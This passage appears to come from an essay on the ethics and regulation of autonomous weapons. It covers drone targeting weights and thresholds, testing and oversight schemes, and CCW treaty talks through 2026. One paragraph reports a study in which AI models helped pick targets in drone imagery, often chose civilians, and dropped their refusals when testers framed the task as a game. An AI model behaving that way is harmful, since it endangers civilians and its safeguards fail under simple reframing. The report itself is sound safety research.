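| Waits for the open road | 50% | 1% | 4.6 | **4.5** |
| Turns back | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The first score is 90 per cent of 10 points, minus 10 per cent of 40. The drone attacks in the village if each civilian counts for 40 points, but waits if each counts for 50. The officer who launches it would see no other difference between the two settings.

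The scores also depend on how the software handles uncertainty. The table uses averages, but Elands and colleagues mention that a designer could judge each option by its worst outcome instead. Whether the drone attacks now or later, the worst outcome is that it misses the tank and kills a civilian, so under that rule it would always turn back. In this example, the choice between averages and worst cases matters more than the weights.

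Any finite weight on civilian lives can also be outweighed by a valuable enough target. At 50 points per civilian, a command post worth 1,001 points would justify killing 20 civilians to destroy it. A designer can prevent this by combining the two methods, so that hard limits first remove the forbidden options and the goal function then chooses among the rest. Elands and colleagues would let the military add such limits. They accept that the drone will sometimes miss the highest-scoring option, but they expect people to trust it more and understand it sooner.

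The weights still matter within the limit. If the only rule is that no strike may endanger more than five bystanders, a drone that gives bystanders no weight will rate a strike that endangers five as no worse than an otherwise identical strike that endangers none.

### What a threshold says about a life

A confidence threshold reflects a moral weight as well as a judgment about the sensors. Suppose a drone sees a person who may be about to attack a patrol, and let *p* be the probability that the person is an attacker. The drone could mistakenly let an attacker go, which we count as a loss of 1, or kill a harmless person, which we count as a loss of *w*.

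The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *w* if the drone fires and *p* if it holds fire. Firing has the lower expected loss only when (1 − *p*) × *w* < *p*, which simplifies to *p* > *w*/(1 + *w*).

| Threshold for firing | Number of missed attackers that are as bad as one wrongful killing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

Raising the confidence threshold for firing from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes a wrongful killing count ten times as much, even though the change looks small. A ministry would therefore do better to ask the parties how many missed attackers are as bad as one wrongful killing, which people can debate even if they cannot picture the difference between 98 and 99 per cent. Engineers can then calculate the threshold from the answer.

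The same reasoning applies to the anti-tank drone in the first example. On its looser setting, the drone found two more tanks but mistook nine more tractors for tanks. That setting makes sense only if hitting a tractor is less than two-ninths as bad as missing a tank, which few ministers would say in public.

The formula leaves things out. Missing a man with a rifle is less serious than missing a truck bomb outside a market, so one threshold cannot suit both. If the drone can circle and look again, holding fire is less risky and the threshold should rise. Some people consider a wrongful killing worse than any number of missed attackers. For them *w* is infinite and the threshold is 100 per cent, which no sensor reaches, so the drone would never fire. Christof Heyns would object even if the drone were certain, so his view requires an absolute rule against targeting people instead of a threshold.

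### Why a 99 per cent detector can be wrong half the time

The formula requires the probability that this person is an attacker. A manufacturer's test usually measures how often the detector is right about people whose status the testers already know, and the two figures can differ greatly.

If 100 of the 10,000 people in a district are attackers, a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time about both attackers and everyone else will flag 99 of the attackers. It will also flag 1 per cent of the 9,900 harmless people, which is another 99, so half of its alarms will be wrong.

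A drone that fired at every alarm would therefore be firing at people who were only 50 per cent likely to be attackers, as if killing a harmless person were no worse than missing an attacker. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy. For 99 per cent of the alarms to be right, the detector could mistake only 1 in 9,900 harmless people for an attacker, instead of 1 in 100.

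How reliable the alarms are depends as much on where the weapon is used as on the weapon itself. Where half the people are attackers, 99 per cent of the alarms are right, but where only one in a thousand is, about 91 per cent are wrong. Moving a drone from a trench line to a town can therefore make it unreliable even if its software stays the same, which is a strong argument for the ICRC's demand that armies confine such weapons to small areas with few civilians.

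A second sensor helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose it is also right 99 per cent of the time and checks everyone the first one flagged. It would confirm about 98 attackers and 1 harmless person, so 99 per cent of the final alarms would be right. But two cameras may well both mistake a farmer's long-handled shovel for a weapon.

The percentage on an operator's screen does not solve the problem either. Image-recognition software often gives confidence scores that are too high, and attackers may have been far more common in its training pictures than they are in the district. The computer vision specialist on the Dutch panel was right to distrust a figure that reassured the soldiers.

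### Objections to coding ethics

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, objects to this approach. In a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's collection, Schwarz argues that writers on autonomous weapons increasingly treat ethics as an engineering problem and leave the people the weapons kill out of the discussion. One of Schwarz's examples is the philosopher Eric Riesen, who argues that armies may be obliged to use these weapons because they spare soldiers physical danger, trauma and guilt. Riesen accepts that sometimes nobody will be to blame for a death, and treats this rather like an engineering tolerance. In Schwarz's reading, people who argue this way worry about what killing does to the killer instead of about the killing itself.

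Schwarz holds that moral agency depends on relations between people who know that they can hurt one another. A person deciding whether to kill imagines what might follow, can do something unexpected and knows that others will judge the decision. An algorithm instead calculates which option scores best. If an officer uses such a system in the decision, the officer's responsibility becomes harder to see. Schwarz borrows the term "agency laundering" for this effect.

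A road accident illustrates how this happens. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software did not account for pedestrians outside a crossing, and the engineers had built in a delay before emergency braking. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking away, but not the company.

This objection is convincing against the claim that a machine can take over a soldier's conscience. It is weaker against the arithmetic, because a drone that fires at a certain level of confidence has a moral weight built into it whether or not anybody works it out. The formula at least lets an outsider ask who chose 99 to 1. The ministry could make laundering harder by recording who approved each weight and threshold, and why.

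In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), Schwarz complains that work on "responsible AI" mostly concerns compliance with the law, although lawful acts are not always ethical. A governor that contains only the law of war and the rules of engagement has the same limitation. If the parties want stricter rules, they have to add them deliberately.

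In *The Artificial Conscience of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2018), the lawyer Guido Noto La Diega calls software that acts as an artificial conscience a "marketing ruse" to make the weapons acceptable. He imagines a rule that lets a machine attack a terrorist if fewer than ten children are nearby, and asks who could legitimately decide, once and for all, that nine dead children are worth it. He also argues that programmers who answer to nobody would choose the values, that a machine loaded with too many values might become unreliable, and that ethics requires feelings that machines lack.

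The question about legitimacy is the strongest of these objections, and a better program cannot answer it. A public vote in a legislature would answer part of it, though the children would probably live in another country. The argument about feelings matters less, because a governor can refuse an attack without feeling anything. On marketing, the phrase certainly implies more than a list of constraints can deliver. Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* used it in a headline about Arkin's work, but noted that it was unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon would use the system. No army is known to have fielded it since.

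Enemies can exploit any fixed rule they discover, whether they read it in a published goal function or work it out from the drone's behaviour. Human soldiers face such tricks too, but they can become suspicious if all the enemy's trucks suddenly display red crosses.

The most awkward technical objection is that enforcing the rules depends on software that learns. A governor can enforce a ban on attacking ambulances only if another program recognises the ambulance, and that program is usually a neural network, a mass of numbers adjusted during training. An inspector can read the ban, but there is no line of code defining an ambulance for the inspector to check.

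General-purpose models are worse in this respect, since even their restraint is learned. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published in November, reports that AI models usually complied when asked to find people and targets in drone and satellite images, and often targeted civilians. Models that refused later complied when the testers made the task look like a game, so an army should not count such a refusal as one of its red lines.

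### Starting with a few simple rules

The Australian researchers Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz propose a more modest program. They want weapons to recognise a short list of things that nobody may attack, such as the red cross and other protected symbols, protected sites and clear signs of surrender, and to call off the strike when they detect one. They don't expect a machine to judge proportionality or decide who is a combatant. An army could put the recognition software in an ordinary guided missile as well as an autonomous drone.

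Several of the objections are weaker against rules like these. The rules come from treaties that states have already accepted, so no programmer has to invent them. They are also public, so the enemy learns little new from a weapon that follows them. Fighters who paint a red cross on an ammunition truck can stop the weapon from attacking it, but they break the law of war by doing so, and the army can still send people to check the truck.

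Under the threshold formula, if a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the weapon should hold fire whenever there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the vehicle is an ambulance. The detector can therefore raise many false alarms and still be adequate, which makes it much easier to build than one that must be nearly certain before it flags an ambulance.

But a symbol protects only those who display it where the sensor can see it. American investigators said the hospital in Kunduz had no recognised emblem visible to the gunship's crew at night. Software that stored the hospital's coordinates, which the Americans already had, would have been more useful there than a camera trained to recognise red crosses. Most civilians neither display an emblem nor appear on a list. Minimal rules are worth having in any weapon because they would prevent some of the clearest wrongs, but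 they give no protection to a farmer on a tractor.

### Testing before use

Lawyers carrying out a legal review need evidence of how a weapon's software responds to an ambulance, a crowd or a man with his hands up, because they can't judge software just by reading about it.

The most ambitious attempt to supply such evidence is ASIMOV, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well a machine handles it, but it does not build weapons or write their software. In January 2024 DARPA invited proposals for breaking ethical values down into things that testers can measure. That December DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what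 we're trying to do is even possible."

DARPA promised that the work would be public and that anyone could use the resulting tools. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes a two-phase, 24-month programme, which would end about now if it started with the contracts. By early December 2026, DARPA did not appear to have announced final results or an agreed benchmark.

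ASIMOV has probably led to one detailed product, a benchmark that DARPA paid for and that *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) described in May. The paper does not name ASIMOV, but several of the researchers work for Kitware or for Duality Robotics, whose simulator they used, and Duality AI (2025) had announced that it was working with Kitware on the programme.

REBAR starts from the five principles that the Defense Innovation Board wrote in 2019. Diller and colleagues divided them into 43 attributes, then into 121 behaviours, and finally into 135 things that a simulator can record. One of these is whether the drone detects a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it. Each simulated flight also has a difficulty score from 0 to 100, based on conditions such as rain, fog and altitude. The score reflects only the easiest condition, so a flight through thick fog and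 light rain is scored only on the light rain.

Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated quadcopter that searched for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marked what it found. They varied the number of civilians and their distance from the targets across 215 set-ups. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in the easy set-ups, and they concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. Better cameras would not have helped, because the drone recognised the civilians and the fault lay in how it decided what to mark.

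This result is useful because the drone would have passed a test of accuracy or mission success. It also shows why a ministry should not average the scores. The only score that matters to a village is the one on bystanders, and a failure there could almost disappear in an average of 43 attributes.

The score can also rise when a drone performs worse. In a worked example, a drone passes all three checks on its first run and scores 30. On the second run it fails the easiest check, which is then left out of the calculation, and its score rises to 50. Diller and colleagues also publish the share of checks passed, which falls from 100 to 66 per cent in the example. A ministry that quoted only the score could present the failure as an improvement. The user can also adjust the tables that define difficulty, so an inspector should lock them before the tests begin.

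Someone also has to decide which answers count as correct in a test. DARPA says a key part of its *ASIMOV* programme is adherence to *commander's intent*, the military term for what a commander wants an operation to achieve. But a drone could follow a brutal commander's intent perfectly. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes a way to test an imaginary autonomous weapon in which the tester balances the protection of friendly troops against proportionality. The parties who agreed on the weapon's weights should therefore also supply the weights for its tests, or the testers will choose their own.

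Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. To be 95 per cent confident that a drone would attack fewer than 1 harmless person in 9,900, testers would need about 30,000 encounters without a mistake. REBAR's software can generate tens of thousands of variations on a scene. But simulated people behave only as the designers expect, and Diller and colleagues acknowledge that simulation can't show whether a physical kill switch works or whether the drone resists tampering. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, similarly concludes that such benchmarks are necessary but not sufficient, because they can't predict everything a model will do in real conditions or settle whether its actions are right.

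### Watching a weapon from outside

Virginia Dignum, who helped run the Dutch expert panels, worked with Andrea Aler Tubella and other colleagues on the Glass Box, a way to check a system without looking inside it. In the first stage, people translate each value into norms, and each norm into observable requirements. In the second, an observer checks the system's inputs and outputs against those requirements.

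For the anti-tank drone, the value might be care for the wounded. The norm would be that the drone must not attack medical vehicles, and the requirement would be that it must turn away within two seconds when a marked ambulance comes within 200 metres of its target. An observer can test this by driving a marked ambulance across a firing range. The manufacturer does not have to reveal its code, and the method works equally well for a neural network that contains no readable rule.

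The method has two weak points. First, the translation may lose some of the rule's meaning, since a drone can meet this requirement perfectly and still attack a pickup truck full of wounded people. Second, in a real war there may be no observer, and one that relies only on the drone's own camera will miss the same ambulance the drone missed. The drones in the Bakhmut test sent back nothing, so the second stage would have been impossible there.

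A recorder fills part of the gap. In the REBAR tests, the drone logged its movements, the objects it recognised and its decisions. With all three records, an investigator can tell whether a drone failed to recognise an ambulance or recognised it and attacked anyway. The first fault calls for better training images or a narrower area of use, and the second calls for a change to the rules.

Investigators also need to know what the commander had authorised. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a military "advance control directive" that would set out, before a mission, what an autonomous system may do. It is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, which tells doctors what to do if a patient loses the ability to decide. The people responsible would first rehearse the system's decisions in simulation at a speed they could follow. Engineers would slow down a simulated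 missile defence, and speed up a long submarine patrol to keep people attentive. After an incident, lawyers could compare the record with the directive.

This would give officers a more useful role than watching a machine that is too fast for them. Devitt proposes the method but leaves others to set the limits. The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because patients accept risks to themselves, while commanders accept them mostly on behalf of other people.

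### Changing the rules after an incident

Even a well-tested drone will eventually do something the parties did not intend. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, by Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd, Elands and other colleagues at TNO, describes how lessons from such incidents could reach the people who can act on them. The paper divides the work into governance, design, development and operation. Governance changes slowly and sets the terms for design and development, while operations change from day to day and supply the evidence.

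Their example is a base in a city that attackers ram with car bombs disguised as ordinary traffic. The army installs rapid-fire guns that can stop a light vehicle near the gate once a guard gives the order. Bystanders may be in the line of fire, and the guard may pick the wrong car. If 1 car in 10,000 carried a bomb, a detector that was right 99 per cent of the time would flag about 100 innocent cars for every bomb.

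Suppose the guns kill a family whose driver accelerated by mistake. The army could change its operations by retraining the guards. The developers could add pictures of nervous drivers to the training images. Designers could put concrete blocks on the approach to slow every car, which would give the guards more time and might save more lives than better software. Those responsible for governance could ban the guns in cities. If the inquiry stops at the guards' training, nobody will consider the other three changes.

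Heijnen and colleagues insist that developers should not settle moral questions while writing code, but should return any impossible or unclear requirement to the people who set it. They also point to a stage that other schemes neglect, between development and the mission, when soldiers configure the system for a particular place. An officer who enlarges the search area at that stage can invalidate much of the earlier testing.

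They acknowledge that people outside the army may lack the time and money to take part, or may fear that the army will use their names to make itself look good. They hope to include residents of the area where the weapon operates, but have not worked out how. They are still trying the method on realistic cases.

Nobody in the loop has the authority to suspend the weapon while the others talk, either, and an army at war has strong reasons to keep using it. The parties should agree beforehand which incidents will suspend the weapon automatically, and require somebody outside the ministry to approve its return to use.

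### When the design is secret

The manufacturer and the ministry can both test the drone, but both want it to pass. An inspector who has a security clearance and whom the ministry cannot dismiss would be a better checker. The inspector could do the job without the blueprints, using a firing range, a few drones taken at random from the production line, and test scenes kept from the manufacturer so that its engineers cannot train the software to pass them.

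The inspector also has to know that the drones at the front are the same as the ones tested on the range. It can help to use a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the software and all its settings. Even a tiny change produces a different code. The inspector records the fingerprint of the approved version, and technicians compare it with those of the drones in service. The code does not reveal the settings. Elands and colleagues suggest using blockchain, a type of shared record that is hard to alter secretly, to prevent tampering with the goal function. But a fingerprint cannot prevent an officer from sending an approved drone to the wrong place.

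Allied states that buy the weapon can demand their own tests. Once it is in use, the people it is used against can check it too. Investigators learned things from the hardware of the drone that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia that Russia would not have told them. Humanitarian organisations and journalists can visit strike sites and compare what they find with the list of permitted targets, if the ministry has published one.

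These people would each notice different signs that a weapon no longer follows the agreed rules.

| Sign | What may have happened | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The fingerprint has changed without a recorded approval | Somebody altered the software or a threshold | The inspector, the unit's technicians |
| The drone hits kinds of object that are not on the list | The target classes have grown, or recognition is failing | Residents, journalists, the enemy's investigators |
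| Missions last longer or move closer to towns | More of the alarms are now false | The inspector, residents |
| Operators approve nearly every strike within seconds | The human check has become a formality | The inspector, the operators |
| Flight records are missing after disputed strikes | The recorder is faulty, or somebody is hiding something | The inspector, the legislature |
| Strikes go wrong more often than in the tests | The enemy has adapted, or the tests were too easy | The inspector, humanitarian organisations |

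Even a drone that meets its specification makes mistakes, so one bad strike does not prove that it has drifted. Suppose the parties accepted an error in 1 strike out of 100, and investigators find 3 errors in the first 50. A drone that still met the standard would make 3 or more errors in 50 strikes only about once in 70 times, which is enough reason to ground it and investigate. The calculation works only if investigators examine every strike or a random sample. If the army chooses which strikes to examine, it can keep the measured error rate as low as it likes.

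## Carrying competing moral views into international rules

States need common rules because careful limits on one country's drones do not protect its people from another country's. They have discussed such rules since 2014, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years writing a text, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding.

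### How the CCW makes rules

The CCW is a short treaty from 1980. States attach protocols to it, each covering one kind of weapon. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state can belong to the convention and stay out of some protocols. The convention has 128 parties, and the protocol on blinding lasers had 111 in May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

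Only parties to the treaty make decisions, but other states, UN bodies, the ICRC, campaign groups and academics attend as observers, and the chair customarily lets them speak. Because this is only a custom, it is easy to challenge. Shortly before the November conference, Magnus Løvold, who campaigns for an autonomous weapons treaty and writes a newsletter about the talks, reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) that diplomats expected Russia to object to observer organisations speaking, particularly the European Union. Russia did object, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes how this disrupted the first day. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they worked out the final wording behind closed doors.

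The chair of the expert group writes the drafts. From 2024 to 2026 the chair was Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, who produced a "rolling text" and revised it as states commented. According to the transcript of a September preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that the group had spent 30 formal days on the work and that observers had also submitted papers and proposed wording. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) records that he consulted observers separately online in January. A campaign group can therefore propose wording to the chair, but the wording stays in the text only if every party accepts it.

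Consensus at the CCW means that no party objects, so each of the 128 parties has a veto. This favors states that want to keep the law as it is, because the law doesn't change when talks fail. A state that wants a ban can use its veto only to stop a weaker rule. This happened in 2011, when the United States and other large holders of cluster munitions wanted a protocol that would have let them keep many of these weapons. About 50 states objected because they did not want to undermine an existing, stricter treaty.

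### How a moral argument became eleven principles

In his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns argued that machines should not hold power over human life. He called on every state to suspend the testing, production and use of autonomous weapons, and he wanted a panel that would include philosophers as well as lawyers, roboticists and soldiers. Governments took the subject to the CCW instead, which changed the debate. In a human rights body, diplomats can ask whether a state may let a machine kill anyone at all, including a suspect at a police roadblock. At the CCW they discuss armed conflict, in which soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers, so they mostly ask whether an army can use a weapon within the rules.

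The first CCW meeting on the subject, in May 2014, lasted four days and settled nothing, but it brought together people who held the main moral positions. Heyns spoke, and Ronald Arkin debated Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns for a ban. The organisers invited only men as experts, and campaigners complained. Five parties asked for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See. The Holy See gives the Catholic Church a seat and a veto, which no other religious body or campaign group has.

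The most influential phrase, "meaningful human control", came from campaigners. Article 36, a small British group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews, began writing about it in 2013, and diplomats soon adopted it. People without a vote can influence the talks by giving diplomats useful terms, but they cannot control how diplomats later change them. In September 2026 the American delegate praised the expert group for explaining "control and human judgment", a phrase that does not require the control to be meaningful or human. Italy's delegate added that people could exercise control directly or indirectly.

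The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) set up the formal expert group, and in 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles from its work. The first confirms that the law of war applies fully to these weapons. Another keeps people responsible for decisions to use them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under other principles, states should review new weapons, protect them from theft and hacking, and avoid describing them as if they were human. One principle reflects Arkin's hope that the technology might help armies obey the law.

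Heyns's objection is missing. The introduction says only that "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group. Robert Sparrow's concern about accountability fared best, probably because armies already hold officers responsible for attacks, so the principle did not require any of them to give up a weapon.

### What states agreed in November 2026

In 2023 the parties gave the expert group three years to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries said in September 2025 that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did. The group adopted its elements on 4 September 2026. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to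 negotiate a treaty based on the remaining text. Human Rights Watch took much the same view in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

The Review Conference, which the parties hold about every five years, had to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

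| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| **Adopted** | An instrument whose legal force is undecided | 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued in a working paper that states could update a non-binding text more easily than a treaty and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It added that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Arkin made the same argument, but he wanted a moratorium first. Russia's delegate had said in September that existing law was enough, that these weapons had great advantages, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

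In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traces how the wording changed over the last two days. A clear majority had backed Peru's plan to "negotiate" a "protocol". By Thursday evening, both words had alternatives beside them in square brackets, which usually mark disagreement. On Friday, the protocol became an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then that phrase was removed. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still said that states would negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

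Løvold's account relies on what delegates told him about a closed meeting, and the official final document does not name the states that objected. But it fits Russia's earlier public statements, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to Russian and American opposition.

Under the new mandate, the expert group will write the instrument in 2027 and 2028, starting on 1 March 2027, and recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition of campaign groups, thought the mandate had been diluted. It had counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty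 at the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots), though Jurist notes that the figure includes states that are only open to negotiating one.

Thöni has a point, because the group can now draft the instrument itself, whereas before it could only list what one might contain. But the critics are right about power, because the group must also agree on its recommendation by consensus. Russia or the United States can therefore block a binding protocol in 2028, as they could in 2026.

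### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Many states and the ICRC want a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and set conditions for the others. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers follows a similar pattern. It bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but armies may keep lasers that measure distances or guide bombs if they take precautions against blinding anyone.

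The two-part structure suits people who disagree about principle, because each side can get what it cares about most without accepting the other's reasons. People who share Heyns's view would get a red line against machines that target human beings. People who worry most about their own soldiers and cities could keep the Phalanx gun and the interceptors that shoot down Shahed drones. Arkin's supporters would find the red line harder to accept, but they might accept it if the treaty required its parties to review the evidence after, say, ten years.

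Whether the bargain is fair depends on which weapons are banned. One option is to ban any weapon that cannot comply with the law of war. Nobody objects to that, because armies are already forbidden to use such weapons. Another is to ban any weapon whose behaviour its user cannot predict. The ICRC complained before the conference that this ban had wide support but was left out of the September text. A ban on weapons that target people would go furthest, and the expert group never discussed it in detail.

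The expert group's drafts show how different moral views can appear in the same text. In *Code and Conflict*, Elizabeth Minor (2025), who works on policy for Stop Killer Robots, quotes the version that states discussed in March 2025.

The draft covered weapons that, once in use, "identify and/or select, and engage a target" with nobody stepping in. This wording focuses on Heyns's concern that someone could be killed without any person having chosen the victim. It was also broad, because a weapon that only selected its target would count even if a person had identified that target. The September version covers weapons that identify, select and attack, and that can kill. It excludes cases where the person planning the attack decides on the specific target and the time of the attack.

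A second phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgement", expresses the demand that somebody be answerable. "Context-appropriate" made it acceptable to more states, since a navy could leave its Phalanx guns running while France insisted on a person in the loop. Because it allows both, the phrase does not settle how much control is enough.

The draft also mentioned measures to "limit the types of targets, duration, geographical scope, and scale of the operation". These limits are meant to protect civilians, and their wording closely follows the ICRC's advice. They would prevent more mistakes than any general statement about control, because a detector that works well on a trench line can be wrong most of the time in a town. The September elements keep these limits but call only for "appropriate" ones, and they require a way to switch the weapon off only where feasible. They also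 repeat that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

France's delegate said in September that the elements contained clear prohibitions as well as regulations. The ICRC disagreed, arguing that the group had only confirmed general principles of existing law. The ICRC seems right, because the elements do not appear to ban any weapon that an army could lawfully use today. The bargain has so far produced the regulations that one side wanted but not the red line that the other wanted.

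Even a ban on targeting people would allow the anti-tank drone in the earlier examples, subject to regulation, because it targets an object. But a tank has three or four people inside. If it is wrong for a machine to kill a soldier whom nobody has considered individually, it is hard to see why it would be right when the soldier is inside a tank. Distinguishing people from objects is defensible on practical grounds, since software recognises tanks more reliably than it recognises combatants, and few civilians ride in tanks. The distinction helps protect civilians but only partly reflects Heyns's principle, so his followers would be accepting a compromise.

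### Whether public conscience already counts as law

Some campaigners argue that the law already condemns these weapons because of the Martens clause. The clause came out of a moral disagreement at the Hague peace conference of 1899, where delegates could not agree whether civilians who took up arms against an occupying army were lawful fighters. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed a declaration that, in cases the treaty did not cover, people were still protected by established custom, "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience". States later put a version of the clause into Additional Protocol I and the preamble of the CCW.

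Lawyers read the clause in three main ways. On the narrowest reading, it is a reminder that customary law still applies when no treaty does. On a middle reading, lawyers should prefer the more humane interpretation when a rule is unclear. On the broadest reading, humanity and public conscience are enough by themselves to make a weapon unlawful. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic came close to this reading in 2018, when they argued that autonomous weapons fail both tests because machines can't feel compassion and because most people, many experts and a growing number of governments oppose these weapons.

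Opponents reply that the clause only fills gaps, and that there is no gap if, as Russia maintains, the law of war already covers these weapons fully. But while the law applies to a drone's confidence threshold, it does not set its value, which leaves room for at least the middle reading.

The reply about polls is better. Polls do not make law, and on this subject the answers change with the wording of the question. Conscience also suggests more thought than a half-minute answer. Peter Asaro, who supports a ban, has argued that people discover what public conscience requires through open debate, not by counting answers. If so, a citizens' panel that has heard from soldiers, engineers and survivors would be better evidence of public conscience than a poll, and governments' votes would add to that evidence.

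The International Court of Justice faced a similar question in 1996, when it advised the UN General Assembly on whether nuclear weapons were lawful. The judges called the Martens clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology", but they did not find that it banned nuclear weapons outright. They also held that the Assembly's many resolutions against those weapons did not establish a customary ban, because so many states had voted no or abstained.

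The same reasoning would probably defeat a claim that public conscience has already banned autonomous weapons, since several of the states that build them vote against restrictions. The clause still has uses. The ICRC's guide to legal reviews advises states to consider it when they assess a new weapon, so a ministry's lawyers should at least ask what the public would find intolerable. The clause also gives people outside government a legal as well as a political reason to demand a hearing.

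### Ways round the veto

Under Article 8 of the CCW, which most accounts of the talks leave out, any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN must call a conference to negotiate it if a majority of the parties agree. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts that majority at 65 and counts 66 parties among the states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, which is apparently enough. However, some of those 66 might not want to confront Washington, and a conference would not necessarily end the veto. Article 8 requires states to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which they adopted by consensus, so Russia could argue that it can still block a protocol.

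In the UN General Assembly, every member state has one vote and none has a veto. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. In May 2025 the Assembly also held two days of consultations, which were open to states outside the CCW and gave more room to human rights and ethics. Campaign groups could contribute but not vote. At Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Gerald Folkvord of Amnesty International thanked Austria for taking the subject out of the CCW's "exclusive club".

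So far this route has produced a report on states' views and several non-binding resolutions. The resolutions are also compromises. United Nations Resolution 80/57 warns that the weapons may spread and make conflict more likely, but accepts that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances", so Heyns and Arkin could each cite it in support of their views.

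The Assembly can also produce treaties. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. In 2017 a conference set up by the Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, with strong encouragement from campaigners. No state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

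Governments can also negotiate outside the UN, as they did over landmines. After CCW members agreed in 1996 only to restrict anti-personnel mines, Canada invited every willing government to return within 14 months to sign a ban. Austria wrote the first draft. The ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines spoke and proposed wording in the negotiations but could not vote. Folkvord recalled that progress began when people from the affected regions joined the discussion. Decisions needed only a two-thirds majority, so when the United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, the others could refuse. In December 1997, 122 states signed the ban, and members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines.

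The ban on cluster munitions came about in the same way. At the CCW's 2006 Review Conference, Austria regretted that five years of work on anti-vehicle mines had ended without agreement, according to the United Nations summary record. Norway then invited willing states to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW, and 107 of them adopted one in Dublin in May 2008. Survivors took part throughout, including Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian deminer who had lost his arms and legs to a cluster bomblet. The treaty obliges members to provide medical care and other support for victims, and defines victims to include their families and communities. Generals and engineers probably wouldn't have written that definition by themselves. The treaty also accommodates military allies by letting members fight alongside states that use the weapons.

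Survivors and campaigners influenced both treaties, but the rules were also strict because the governments negotiating them had chosen to take part and mostly wanted a ban already. Nobody can tell how much the same campaigners would have achieved if Russia and the United States had taken part.

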